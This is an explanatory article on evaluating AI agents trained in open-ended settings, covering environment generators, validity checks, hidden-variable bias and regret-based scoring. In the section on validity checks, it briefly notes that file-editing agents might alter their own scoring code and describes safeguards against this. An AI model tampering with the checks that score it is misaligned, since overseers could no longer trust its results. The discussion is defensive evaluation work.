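# Evaluating AI agents without a fixed distribution of test environments: methods from open-endedness research

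## Why open-ended learning has no fixed test distribution

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a simulated maze, a web browser or a road, and chooses actions in it. Testers usually run an agent on cases that were not used in its training and average the results. In open-ended learning, the tasks, opponents or surroundings keep changing as the agent improves, ideally without end. This leaves testers with no agreed pool of cases to draw from, so the researchers who build these systems have had to develop other ways to evaluate them. Some of these methods have been used in safety work, including one in the safety evaluation of Meta's Llama 3 language models, as Samvelyan reported in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

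Developers still test many open-ended systems on a held-out suite, a fixed set of levels that they keep out of training and use as a stable reference. A "level", a term taken from video games, is one fully specified environment. Evaluators therefore need to know what they can and cannot infer from a score on such a suite when the agent's training had no fixed distribution.

### What test accuracy measures

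Test accuracy is an average. A tester collects n cases, each an input x with a correct answer y, runs the model f on all of them and computes

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is one minus this number. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call R̂ the empirical error and set it against the quantity people usually want, the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. That is the error the model would make on average over an endless supply of fresh cases from the same source.

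The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test cases are independent of the model (so nobody may train on them), are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. With 1,000 cases and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the score has a standard error of about one percentage point. With care and money, evaluators can usually obtain a large, clean test set. But when they use the score as a forecast, they also assume that future cases will come from the same distribution, and more test data from the old source cannot check that assumption. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87 per cent. That figure is a good estimate of accuracy on more digits of the same sort, but it provides no basis for predicting accuracy on digits traced on a steamed-up window.

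Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, adopted the same design. In a setting that *Explore-Go* (2024) describes as common, the experimenter samples training and test tasks from one distribution, then scores the agent on the test tasks without letting it learn further. Several environments in the popular Procgen and Minigrid benchmarks fit this setting. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap, by analogy with supervised learning, as the difference between the training score and the test score.

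### A maze with free parameters

In a simple five-by-five grid maze, the agent starts in one cell, the goal is in another, and each of the remaining 23 cells is either floor or wall. A level, written θ, is one complete arrangement of the grid. The level space Θ is the set of all possible levels. For this maze it has 25 × 24 × 2²³ members, about five billion, including many in which walls cut the agent off from the goal. A level distribution gives each level a probability. A generator is the program, learned model or search process that produces the levels in practice. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used a larger maze of this kind, in which one generator placed the agent first, then the goal, then one obstacle at each later step.

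An evaluation tests the agent's policy, written π, which is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The policy's return on a level is the total reward it collects there, usually with later rewards discounted. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. A policy that reaches the goal after 10 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. One that takes 40 steps has a return of about 0.67, and one that never reaches the goal has a return of 0.

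Dennis and colleagues called the formal object an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process. Most of its components are standard: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, what the agent can observe (in their maze, only the cells near it), a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for rewards, and the discount factor. They added Θ, the free parameters. The object describes a family of environments, and choosing a setting θ of those parameters specifies one of them. The definition also lets the parameters change from one time step to the next, as when gusts of wind push a robot, though in the maze θ is fixed for a whole episode.

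In this notation the return of a policy on one level is U_θ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t, and its average over a level distribution P is

U_P(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · U_θ(π).

Test accuracy is the special case of the formula in which every level lasts a single step and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer. The result depends heavily on P. Suppose a policy solves 95 per cent of levels with scattered walls and 20 per cent of levels with winding corridors. If 90 per cent of levels have scattered walls, its success rate is 87.5 per cent. If the two kinds are equally common, the same policy's success rate is 57.5 per cent.

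The simplest way to choose P is domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, regardless of how the agent is doing. Robotics researchers have used it with some success to train policies in simulation for real machines. It also suits evaluation, because the distribution is fixed and a fresh batch of levels gives a valid estimate of the agent's average performance. But randomly placed blocks seldom line up into corridors, so an agent can do well on nearly every generated level and still fail in anything a person would call a maze. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) adds that the distribution is often an accident of how somebody wrote the level-generating code. Choosing a uniform distribution follows what decision theorists call the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason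 to think one more likely than another. This is a convention for getting started and provides no information about the world the agent will meet.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

People may mean different things when they say a system has no test distribution, and which measurements are useful depends on what they mean.

Sometimes the deployment distribution exists but nobody knows it. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, objects in a real warehouse bin are stacked or scattered with some definite frequency, but the developer of the picking robot cannot specify it. Jiang describes this as the move from decisions under risk, where the probabilities are available, to decisions under ignorance, where they are not. The best remedy is to collect cases. Dennis and colleagues concede that automatic environment design may be unnecessary when designers have an accurate model of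 the test environment or can list the cases that matter, and an ordinary test average will probably do as well in those situations.

An average score requires weights for how common each level is, and nobody has those weights when the cases can't be collected. It makes more sense to look at the levels where the policy does worst. Regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the return the policy obtained, and a tester can search for the level with the most regret without knowing how common that level is. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is here the mean success rate on a given percentage of levels, taken from those where the policy does worst. It depends on the weights less than a plain average does, but it still depends on them because someone has to draw the sample in which those worst levels appear. Both measures are directly relevant to safety. As Dennis and colleagues point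 out, many of the risks of AI systems come from unexpected behaviour in situations the designer had not considered. A policy can have a good average score and still fail in a few of those situations.

The training distribution can also move because the generator reacts to the agent. In that case, the deployment distribution may be well known. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are rarely icy. Ice is difficult, so a generator that favors instructive levels will produce a lot of it, and the car may learn to treat ice as common and drive very slowly in fair weather.

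Their analysis shows when this shift does harm. Write τ for everything the agent has seen and done so far. The value of a policy at that point is an average over the levels the agent might be in:

V(π | τ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ).

If τ is enough to identify the level, that level's weight equals 1 and the others equal 0, so it no longer matters how often the generator made that level. This is the case when a maze's walls are in plain view. When a driver cannot see ice in advance, the weights stay spread over several levels, the best action depends on them, and training has supplied the wrong ones. The argument assumes that the generator produces every deployment level at least occasionally. If it never produces some of them, the policy may perform poorly there because it has not practiced on them.

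A reactive generator also makes the training score an unreliable measure of progress. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two language models together, one that writes tasks and one that attempts them. The task writer's reward is exp(−β(p̂ − α)²), where p̂ is the other model's success rate on a batch of tasks, α is the target rate of 0.5, and β sets how steeply the reward falls as p̂ moves away from α. If this works as intended, the agent succeeds about half the time both early and late in training, however much it has learned. Measuring progress therefore requires a comparison that stays fixed while the generator changes, such as a held-out suite, a frozen sample from the level space, or an archive, which is a stored collection of earlier agents, levels or opponents. If the deployment frequencies are known, testing on levels drawn at those frequencies would also reveal the over-cautious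 driver.

The space of possible tasks can also grow. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) calls a simulator static if its factors of variation stay the same throughout training, even when their settings span a vast number of tasks. The five-by-five maze is static because no choice of θ can put a locked door in it. The paper's running example is a virtual assistant that shops and makes bookings on the web for its user. New sites, products and page designs keep arriving, and a simulator built beforehand may have no setting for them. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction for language-model agents. It separates "difficulty-driven" evolution, which fits the complexity of tasks to the agent, from "scaling-driven" evolution, which widens the range of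 environments or introduces new structures.

Growth undermines worst-case measures as well as averages, because the hardest level in today's Θ may be easy compared with one that appears next month. Evaluators can still compare later agents and tasks with archived ones, judge whether the new tasks are both new and learnable, and repeat the tests as the system changes. A single product can need all of these at once. The web assistant, for example, faces an unknown mix of requests, may well train on tasks chosen to target its weaknesses, and works in a world where new tasks appear on their own.

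### Three lines of research

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is motivated by the difficulty developers have in specifying a distribution of levels. The developer supplies only the environment and its free parameters, and a generator keeps choosing levels based on the agent's current performance. Dennis and colleagues define the generator as a function Λ that maps a policy to a distribution over levels. Domain randomisation returns the same uniform distribution for every policy, while their own method, PAIRED, favours levels on which a second agent outscores the one in training. Jiang explains that because UED does not specify a target distribution, researchers test the resulting agents on a wide range of levels, including some outside the training space, such as larger or more crowded mazes.

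Researchers have often tested agents on levels designed by people. In two hard hand-made mazes, each with 10 trials for each of five training runs, PAIRED agents reached the goal 40 per cent and 18 per cent of the time, while agents trained with domain randomisation never did. Samvelyan likewise tested racing agents on Formula 1 tracks that they had not trained on. Results like these are decent evidence that an adaptive generator taught something that random levels did not. But the two mazes were chosen because they are hard, not sampled from a population of mazes, so each success rate describes one maze and doesn't estimate success on mazes in general.

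In co-evolution, agents and their environments or opponents change in response to each other. POET, an early example, evolves terrain together with simulated two-legged walkers. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both policies and environments as Python programs. In each round, the model writes several variants of the current policy, and the system keeps the one that does best on the latest environment. The system then runs every stored policy in every stored environment, 100 episodes per pair, and computes the mixture of policies whose lowest score on any environment is as high as possible. Finally, the model writes several variants of the environment, and the system keeps the one on which that mixture does worst. Over the rounds, empty grids turn into large mazes with chains of keys and locked doors.

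Two runs of this process produce different collections of levels, so averaging their scores would mix results from different tests. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore present one representative run for their main results. To compare methods on the same tests, they use standard benchmarks, which are much simpler than the evolved levels. On three MiniGrid tests, the mixture and a baseline that keeps only the newest policy both scored a perfect 1.00. On the archive of evolved levels, however, newest-only policies had become worse at earlier levels. The mixture is designed to prevent this decline, which the standard tests were too easy to reveal. A driving test in a town that neither method had seen was harder, and there the mixture scored 0.71 and the baseline 0.62, a small difference given two runs and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, respectively.

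Guo and colleagues also contrast their changing stream of tasks with training on a static distribution, but they report their main results on five fixed benchmarks, with gains of up to 40.3 per cent over models of similar size. They probably had little choice, because a stream of tasks fitted to one agent does not allow a fair comparison with other agents.

Fully open-ended learning systems aim to go beyond any single simulator. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette sketch a search process that uses the agent's current policy to generate entirely new environments as computer programs. The search favours environments from which the agent could learn most, with a bonus for variety and a penalty for straying too far from tasks people care about. This is more a research programme than a working system. XLand, DeepMind's large family of generated three-dimensional games, still draws on a space that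 its designers defined. Jiang notes that even the set of real numbers technically qualifies as open-ended, and there is no agreement on what should count.

For a system that kept adding kinds of task, a held-out test suite would still be worth running because it can show whether the agent has kept its old abilities. Claiming that the agent will also cope with tasks invented after the suite was frozen requires a further premise connecting the new tasks to the old ones. On Freiesleben and Zezulka's account of benchmarks, whoever makes the claim must state that premise and give evidence for it.

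## Building the space of test environments

A search for an agent's worst failures can only find levels that the generator can produce, so evaluating an open-ended system starts with building the level space. To do this, the evaluator decides what may vary, chooses a way to generate levels, checks that the levels are valid, and records which kinds the generator produces most often. The last step is easy to neglect because a generator that produces many varied, valid levels looks finished.

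### Deciding what may vary

Craftax is a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights down through a series of dungeon floors. Researchers usually vary it by changing the random seed, which changes the terrain but not the rules. This tests how an agent copes with unfamiliar terrain, but not how it copes with stronger enemies. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) used a language model to rewrite much more of the game, including the player's starting equipment, the enemies' health and damage, and the conditions for unlocking the next floor.

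They used the levels for training, but their results suggest how much this choice matters. Agents trained with the full range of changes had a mean return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds. When the language model could choose only each level's goal, the mean return was 42.82, barely above the 41.59 of an agent trained on the unmodified game.

Some features of the environment and task have to stay fixed, or scores on different levels stop measuring the same ability. In COvolve, a language model writes both policies and environments. In one of its domains, a two-dimensional navigation game, the model may add obstacles, narrow the passages and enlarge the map, but its instructions rule out keys and doors, and the agent's task is always to reach the goal zone. It also helps to note at this stage which of the varying factors the agent can observe, since a skewed distribution of the hidden ones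 does more harm.

### Numbers, rules and written code

The simplest generators describe each level with a short list of numeric parameters, such as the chance of ice on each stretch of road, or the eight numbers that describe the terrain in a common test of simulated walking. Anyone can sample such a space, repeat a test exactly or try values between two settings. The drawback is that the space includes only the kinds of variation its designer chose to include.

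Procedural rules assemble levels from parts. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a generator of this kind, DiscoGen, for agents that design machine-learning algorithms. A short configuration file names the field (image classification, say), the components of the algorithm that the agent must design, the datasets it may experiment on and the hidden datasets that will test the result. For a field with m components, d datasets and b software variants, the number of possible tasks is

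N = 2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

The 2 is the number of possible starting points (an empty template or a working baseline), and the 3 is the number of ways to measure success (final score, energy or time). Each component is either open to the agent or fixed, and at least one must be open, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 combinations. Each dataset is assigned to development, assigned to final testing or left unused, which gives 3ᵈ assignments. The remaining terms remove the assignments that leave development or final testing without a dataset. With six components, four datasets and one variant, the total is 6 × 63 × 50 = 18,900 tasks. Adding a fifth dataset raises it to 68,040.

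Large counts like these are a poor measure of variety. All 18,900 tasks use the same four datasets, and many pairs of tasks differ only in whether one component is open. The rules do give fair assurance that each task will run, because every component has a standard implementation that works with the others.

Language models can write tasks in plain language or environments in program code, which makes the level space far larger and harder to describe. However, Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes levels for a fixed game engine can reconfigure the world but cannot invent new physical laws. Evaluators also lose the assurance that hand-written rules provide, because generated code may crash, contradict its own instructions or describe something impossible.

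### Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) tried the third approach on general-purpose language models. A "scientist" model proposes tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can be used for both roles, as OpenAI's GPT-4o was in the main experiment.

The archive starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round the scientist receives some archived tasks and writes a new family of tasks in Python. A family consists of two specific tasks, instructions for the subject, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If code alone cannot check the answer, the scoring function can pass it to a judge, also based on GPT-4o. The scientist receives the subject's results and has several chances to correct mistakes or adjust the difficulty. To filter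 out repeats, the system finds the five most similar tasks in the archive and prompts GPT-4o to decide whether the new one is interestingly different from them. The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step, and the system records a success if at least 60 per cent of them succeed.

A run of 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and kept 1,330 tasks, or roughly 34 cents per task. The tasks fell into 25 groups, ranging from Sudoku to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end, so the scientist had not run out of new tasks to propose.

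Lu and colleagues then surveyed people with experience using language models. Each participant saw a task's description, its instructions and GPT-4o's answer, and said whether the task made sense, how difficult it was on a five-point scale, and whether the answer was right. They judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores matched the participants' verdicts on the answers with an F1 score of 0.86 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scoring was slightly lenient, passing wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. Agreement was lower on tasks that participants rated very difficult.

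These are good results for a system meant to find behaviour worth a closer look, but they are weaker support for the scores themselves. Participants received $0.25 per task and earned $15.79 an hour on average, so they spent just under a minute on each task. That is long enough to see whether a story has an ending, but seldom long enough to check difficult mathematics, so the disagreements on very difficult tasks may be due as much to the participants as to the judge. The whole survey cost $329.25, enough to pay for at most 1,317 ratings, which is fewer than one for each task the run had kept.

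Even two of the examples that the paper highlights are doubtful. One counts as a surprising success because GPT-4o identifies a solid object from its projections. The front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle of 3 units on top, which on the natural reading makes 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no object fits both. In the other, GPT-4o has to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". Leaving "Dog" in place counts as a failure, but after the capitalisation step there is no lower-case "dog" to replace. Lu and colleagues recommend using the system alongside existing safety and capability tests, not as a substitute for them, which seems right.

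### Keeping generated worlds feasible

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem in COvolve than in a list of language tasks, because COvolve searches for the environment on which the current mixture of policies does worst. In a maze with a sealed-off goal, every policy has a success rate of zero, the lowest possible, so such mazes could dominate the whole process.

Sygkounas and colleagues therefore restrict the model that writes environments to predefined helper functions. In the maze domain, the model can arrange rooms, corridors, doors and keys, but it must use the supplied feasibility functions unchanged. One checks the keys for the doors that the agent must open. Others run a breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the starting square to every square it can reach. If a layout fails, the program tries again up to 1,000 times before reporting failure. In the navigation game,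 the check enlarges every obstacle by the agent's radius before looking for a route, so a gap too narrow for the agent counts as closed. Environments that break these constraints never enter the evaluation.

The driving domain has less protection against unsolvable levels. The instructions forbid large vehicles that might block the road and require the model to leave at least one feasible way of driving. No path search can confirm that the model has done so, because whether a driver can avoid a crash depends on what the other cars and pedestrians do. A score of zero is therefore harder to interpret on a driving level than in a maze.

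*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) applies similar checks to realistic three-dimensional scenes. A coding agent builds streets and city districts in a commercial game engine from a written or pictorial request. Each time the agent changes an object, a rule-based checker checks that objects don't collide, are physically supported and lie within bounds. After each block of construction, a vision-language model compares screenshots with the request. The system sets navigation tasks by using the engine's map of walkable surfaces to choose a start and a goal with a route between them.

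On nine test scenes, the coding agent scored 0.16 for overall quality without help and 0.45 with purpose-built tools. The checks added another 0.10, but part of that gain may come from adapting to the grader, because the same two kinds of check also graded the finished scenes. When building scenes from text, the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.99 for avoiding collisions and 1.00 for gravity but only 0.63 for fidelity to the request, so a valid scene may still not be the one the evaluator wanted to test.

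### How validity checks fail

A path search shows that a route exists, but the level is still unsolvable if, for example, the route takes 300 steps and the episode ends after 200. Mitsides and colleagues use a weaker check, which compiles each generated level and briefly runs an agent in it. About 60 per cent of candidates pass. The check catches broken code, but a level with an unreachable goal could still pass.

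A stronger test of solvability is to have a solver complete the level. The solver does not have to be the agent under test, and it may have advantages the agent lacks, such as a full map. But discarding every level the solver fails would also remove levels that are possible but very hard, which may be the ones the tester most needs.

Low success can also have causes other than difficulty. In Craftax, an agent can ignore the goal of a generated level and collect the game's ordinary rewards for gathering resources or eating. The level then looks too hard even though the agent has hardly tried it. To address this, Mitsides and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice its recent average return on the main game. An evaluator who cannot change the reward can at least record whether the agent attempted the goal.

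An executable evaluator is a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It takes little compute and applies the same criteria every time, including any mistaken ones. In Automated Capability Discovery, a scoring function that crashes returns zero, so a bug in the test is recorded as a failure by the subject. The judge also makes mistakes. It failed GPT-4o for giving 1 and −2.5, the correct solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, and it failed a correct volume for a truncated cone. The cone task asked for detailed working, but the system evaluates only the text after the word "Answer", so the judge probably never saw the working.

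Agents that can edit files might also alter the code that scores them. Goldie and colleagues overwrite any changes to the fixed files before the final test, and they generate the code for the hidden datasets only after the agent has finished.

Testers can find many scoring errors in advance with probes, which are attempts whose correct verdict is already known. In the greeting task from Automated Capability Discovery, the instructions show the message in quotation marks and ask the subject to repeat it exactly. The scoring function correctly accepts "Hello, world!" and rejects an empty reply, but it also rejects a reply that includes the quotation marks, which many people would accept. In a maze, a planner that knows the route should succeed and an agent that stands still should fail. If both get the same score, the evaluator is broken. Probes only catch errors on the kinds of answer that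 testers thought to try.

Near-duplicate tasks are a less obvious problem, because each one works on its own. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 tasks made from 50 templates, with 20 versions of each, and the agent solves either every version of a template or none. At a success rate of 90 per cent, the standard error is then more than four percentage points instead of about one, because there are only 50 independent results. Filters that compare wording may miss duplicates that present the same puzzle with a new story. In the driving domain of COvolve, each new environment differs from the last by exactly one structural change, and Sygkounas and colleagues list stronger diversity checks as future work.

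If the judge and the subject are related models, they may share a misconception, in which case the judge will approve the subject's mistake. In the main experiment of Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the tasks, answered them and, as the judge, marked many of the answers. The judge's slight leniency in the survey results could come from shared misconceptions or from a general leniency in automated judges. An unrelated judge would have to mark the same answers to show which explanation is right.

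Human audit is the best remedy for most of these problems if the auditors have enough time and expertise. They should see a random sample of tasks, including some that the subject passed and some that the filters rejected, because auditing only surprising failures will never reveal a task that the subject passed but should have failed. Having two people rate some of the same tasks shows how far the human verdicts can be trusted.

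### The distribution hidden in every generator

Even a generator that produces only valid levels produces some kinds of level more often than others, whether or not anybody chose the frequencies. In the five-by-five maze of the previous section, 23 cells can each be wall or floor. If the generator tosses a coin for each cell, on average one maze in 4,096 will have three walls or fewer. If it first picks the number of walls, with every number from 0 to 23 equally likely, and then places them at random, the average is one in six. Both methods cover the same level space, and a programmer could reasonably describe either as uniform.

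The same thing happens with procedural rules. Two fields in a generator like DiscoGen might be alike except that one has four datasets and the other five. The field with five has 68,040 tasks and the other has 18,900, so a uniform draw from all the tasks comes from the larger field 78 per cent of the time. Choosing the field first, with equal probability, gives each field half the draws.

When a language model generates the tasks, their frequencies depend on its training, its instructions and the examples it sees. Nobody can inspect these frequencies directly, but changing the model shows their effect. Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as scientist, keeping the same subject, novelty judge and 5,000 rounds. The archive grew to 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, with many more abstract and interdisciplinary tasks, such as designing a language for an alien species.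 GPT-4o's success rate on "discovered tasks" therefore depends on which model generated them. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models, which would widen the coverage, but the resulting mixture would still have its own frequencies.

Validity checks again change how often each kind of environment appears. If a generator proposes equal numbers of open and crowded mazes, and 90 per cent of the open ones pass but only 30 per cent of the crowded ones do, three quarters of the accepted mazes are open. Adaptive generators add a bias that depends on the agents. Jiang compares racing tracks from several generators and finds that random ones have few sharp turns, while PAIRED often ends up producing simple tracks that happen to favour its second agent.

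Evaluators should keep a log of accepted and rejected levels, the reason for each rejection, the exact version of the generator and its instructions, and counts of the features that matter before and after filtering. They cannot tell from this log which levels the generator is unable to produce, but they can identify some of them by comparing its output with that of a second, differently built generator.

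### When an agent learns the generator's odds

As with the icy road, hidden frequencies are most harmful when they concern something the agent cannot see. Jiang and colleagues call the resulting problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. The curriculum, which is the changing selection of training levels, alters how often the agent meets each value of a hidden variable. In their simplest experiment, a game, the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and nothing the agent can see indicates which.

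A correct apple is worth 3 points and a correct banana 10. The apple is correct on 70 per cent of levels, so always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. Always choosing the banana earns more as long as the apple is correct on fewer than 10/13 (about 77 per cent) of levels.

Now suppose that a generator selects levels so that the apple is correct 85 per cent of the time. In training, the apple earns 2.55 on average and the banana 1.5, so the agent learns to choose the apple. Under the true odds, it will then earn 2.1 on average, when choosing the banana would earn 3.0. More training on the same levels would not fix this, because the agent has already learned the choice that those levels reward.

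Generators that look for high regret tend to make the agent swing between strategies. While the agent chooses bananas, its regret is high on levels where the apple is correct, so the generator supplies more of those. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret is higher on the banana levels, and the generator supplies those instead. Jiang and colleagues observed these swings with a method that stores and replays high-regret levels. The method did worse than training on randomly drawn levels.

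The simplest correction is to take the hidden variable out of the generator's control. The generator still sets the number of rooms, but the program redraws the correct fruit for every level at the true odds of 70 to 30. This is enough in this game because the fruit affects nothing until the final choice. It works less well for driving on icy roads, because ice affects the whole drive. If ice is rare in reality, redrawing it at the true rate gives the agent little practice on it.

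SAMPLR, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps the selected levels and corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step it takes the agent's history so far, τ, and works out what the hidden variable θ′ is likely to be if the true odds apply. It then draws a possible current state s from

B(s | τ) = Σ P̄(s | τ, θ′) · P̄(θ′ | τ),

where the sum runs over the values of θ′ and P̄ stands for probabilities under the true odds. A simulator applies the agent's chosen action in that state, and the agent learns from the simulated reward and next state in place of the real ones. In the last room of the fruit game, τ contains no clue about the fruit. The agent is therefore trained as if the banana were correct 30 per cent of the time, even on a level that the generator picked because the apple was correct.

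Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR on simulated Formula 1 tracks with invisible black ice, on which a car can neither accelerate nor brake. In the realistic setting, ice covers about 6 per cent of the track on average. The table gives mean returns over 10 training runs, with standard errors.

| Training method | Realistic ice | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn levels | 581 ± 23 | 95 ± 41 | −76 ± 24 |
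| Replay of high-regret levels, uncorrected | 543 ± 21 | 43 ± 38 | −115 ± 12 |
| Replay with ice redrawn at the true rate | 618 ± 6 | 75 ± 39 | −79 ± 25 |
| SAMPLR | 616 ± 6 | 195 ± 11 | −1 ± 17 |

Both corrections did well in realistic conditions, and SAMPLR was clearly better when there was much more ice than usual. The uncorrected method produced too little ice, although one would expect a generator that selects for difficulty to produce too much. Ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and regret tends to grow with the return available, so the generator produced them more often. Because a generator's bias can be the opposite of what one expects, it needs to be measured.

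SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to any state and the true probabilities of the hidden variable's values. The driving experiment met both requirements, using a second simulator as a perfect model of the first. A developer who has to estimate how common ice is will pass any error on to the agent.

Test scores can go wrong in the same way as training. On a test set where the apple is correct 85 per cent of the time, an agent that always chooses the apple scores 2.55 and one that always chooses the banana scores 1.5, so the worse agent scores higher. Correcting a score is much easier than correcting an agent, provided that the tester recorded the hidden variable. The banana agent averages 10 on banana levels and 0 on apple levels, and weighting these averages by the true odds gives 3.0. The same calculation gives the apple agent 2.1, so the banana agent correctly ranks first.

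## Scoring an agent against the best achievable result

Reweighting a test score, as in the fruit game, works only if the evaluator knows how often each kind of level occurs. Without those frequencies, the evaluator still has to combine a policy's results on many levels into one score, and different ways of combining them can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. The usual choices are the mean return, the worst return and the largest regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return).

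### How three rules rank two policies

Suppose an evaluator tests two policies on three levels. Level C is impossible, so no policy can collect anything on it.

| Level | Best return | Return, policy 1 | Return, policy 2 | Regret, policy 1 | Regret, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean return depends on how the levels are weighted. If A makes up 80 per cent of levels and B and C make up 10 per cent each, policy 1 averages 0.72 and policy 2 averages 0.59. With equal weights, policy 1 averages 0.30 and policy 2 averages 0.33. Policy 1 has the higher mean whenever A is more than 1.5 times as common as B, but the evaluator does not know how common A is relative to B.

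Comparing policies by their worst return requires no weights, but a single impossible level can hide a real difference between them. Both policies get 0 on level C, so they tie, although policy 2 would win by 0.3 to 0 on A and B alone.

Comparing policies by their largest regret doesn't require weights either, and level C has no effect because no policy could have done better there. The largest regret is 0.4 for policy 1 and 0.3 for policy 2, so policy 2 ranks higher. Under this criterion, called minimax regret, the best policy is the one whose largest regret over the level space is smallest.

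Regret also has drawbacks. Comparing regret across levels only makes sense if a point of reward means the same thing on all of them. If the designer halved every reward on level B, the largest regrets would be 0.2 for policy 1 and 0.3 for policy 2, and the ranking would reverse. Regret also doesn't measure harm that no policy can prevent. If level C were a road on which every possible driver crashes, both policies would have zero regret there, but a company deciding whether to send cars down that road would want to know about the crashes. A safety evaluator should list levels with unavoidable harm separately.

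### From decision rules to PAIRED

Decision theorists proposed all three rules decades ago for making choices when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Dennis and colleagues matched each rule to a way of generating training levels. Domain randomisation uses uniform weights, which follows the principle of insufficient reason. If the generator Λ returns the levels on which the policy does worst, training follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the policy with the best worst case. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule corresponds to a Λ that mixes the policy's highest-regret level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the policy.

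The connection extends well beyond these three cases. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in a finite setting, a ranking of deterministic policies corresponds to some generator if and only if it meets two mild conditions. A policy whose best result is worse than another's worst result must not rank above it, and policies that are certain to get the same result must tie. Anyone who chooses a generator therefore also chooses a rule for what counts as a good policy, perhaps unintentionally.

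One argument for minimax regret applies to tasks with a clear line between success and failure. For example, returns from 75 to 100 might count as successes and returns from −1 to 0 as failures. Suppose a cautious policy gets 0 on each of two levels, while a bold one gets 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin picks the cautious policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1, even though only the bold policy succeeds on either level.

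The mean can also rank policies badly. Suppose there are five levels, and one policy gets 75 on all of them. Five other policies each get 0 on one level, different for each policy, and 100 on the other four. Under equal weights these five average 80, so the mean ranks policies that fail on a level above one that never fails. Changing the weights does not help, because at least one of the five will always average 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the better policy in both examples. In the first, the bold policy's largest regret is 1 and the cautious policy's is 100. In the second, the largest regret is 25 for the policy that always gets 75 and 100 for each of the others. More generally, if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will pick a policy that does so, provided the gap between success and failure is wider than the range of returns within either.

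PAIRED, the method Dennis and colleagues built on this idea, trains three learners together. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants, the antagonist is a second agent, and the adversary builds levels. In each round the adversary builds one level, and both agents play several episodes on it. The program then estimates the protagonist's regret as

regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

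The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the regret, and the protagonist learns to lower it. On an impossible level, both the protagonist and the antagonist get zero reward, so the regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward either. In some experiments, only the adversary learned from regret, while the protagonist and antagonist learned from the ordinary reward, which led to more complex behaviour.

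When the protagonist fails a level, the adversary's reward is higher if the level is easy. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T gets a reward of 1 − 0.9·M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist gets 0.91 on a level it finishes in 25 steps and 0.28 on one that takes it 200. If the protagonist fails both levels, the shorter one has the larger estimated regret. The adversary therefore tends to generate the easiest levels that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and these become harder as the protagonist improves.

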